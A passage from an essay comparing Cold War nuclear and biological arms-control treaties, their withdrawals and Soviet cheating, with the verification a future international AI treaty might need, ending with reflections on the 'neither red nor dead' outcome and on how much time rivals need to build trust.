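The treaties that succeeded were more modest. Under the test ban of 1963, each side monitored the other with its own instruments. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the Americans and Soviets destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is one reason only nine have them today. All of these treaties let members leave with a few months' notice, which gives some protection against tyranny.

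It is also one reason the treaties have failed so often. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. It left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty that limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Some governments stayed in a treaty and cheated. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders did not learn the truth for more than a decade.

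Cheating on a treaty might matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. A superpower that hid a few dozen missiles gained little, because the other side still had thousands. A hidden AI project could be decisive if a small lead grew quickly into a large one. An AI treaty would then need stricter inspections than most nuclear treaties had. If only a few countries could afford to build such systems, enforcing the treaty would still require far less than a world government. If leads remain small, governments could tolerate some cheating, as they did in the Cold War.

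### Neither red nor dead

Americans and West Europeans survived the Cold War without coming under communist rule. They never had to make the choice that Gallup put to Americans in 1961, and the Soviet Union broke up thirty years later. Hook had expected the balance of terror to allow this outcome. Russell thought that people could survive only under a world government, and he was wrong at least about the twentieth century.

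The West came out of the Cold War "neither red nor dead", but Poles, Czechs and East Germans lived under communist rule for about four decades, and wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions of people. Some of the people who were subjugated or killed had no part in choosing Western policy.

The third outcome is also easier to see now than it was in 1961. Suppose someone then thought two views equally likely, one that gave the West a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both extinction and subjugation and another that gave it 30 per cent. After the Soviet collapse, this person should think the hopeful view 75 per cent likely to be right, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that the other view was right and the West was lucky.

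Even this may understate the risk of extinction. People could still cite the Cold War as a warning if the Soviet Union had conquered the world, but nobody would be alive to do so if a nuclear war had killed everyone. The Cold War is therefore stronger evidence that countries can avoid subjugation without surrendering or fighting than it is that the risk of extinction was small.

The West also had a lot of time. Stalin died in 1953, but another 36 years passed before Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. By then the two sides had spent decades learning to communicate in a crisis and to inspect each other's weapons. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. That might be long enough for useful work on alignment, but rival governments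 may need much longer to learn to trust each other.
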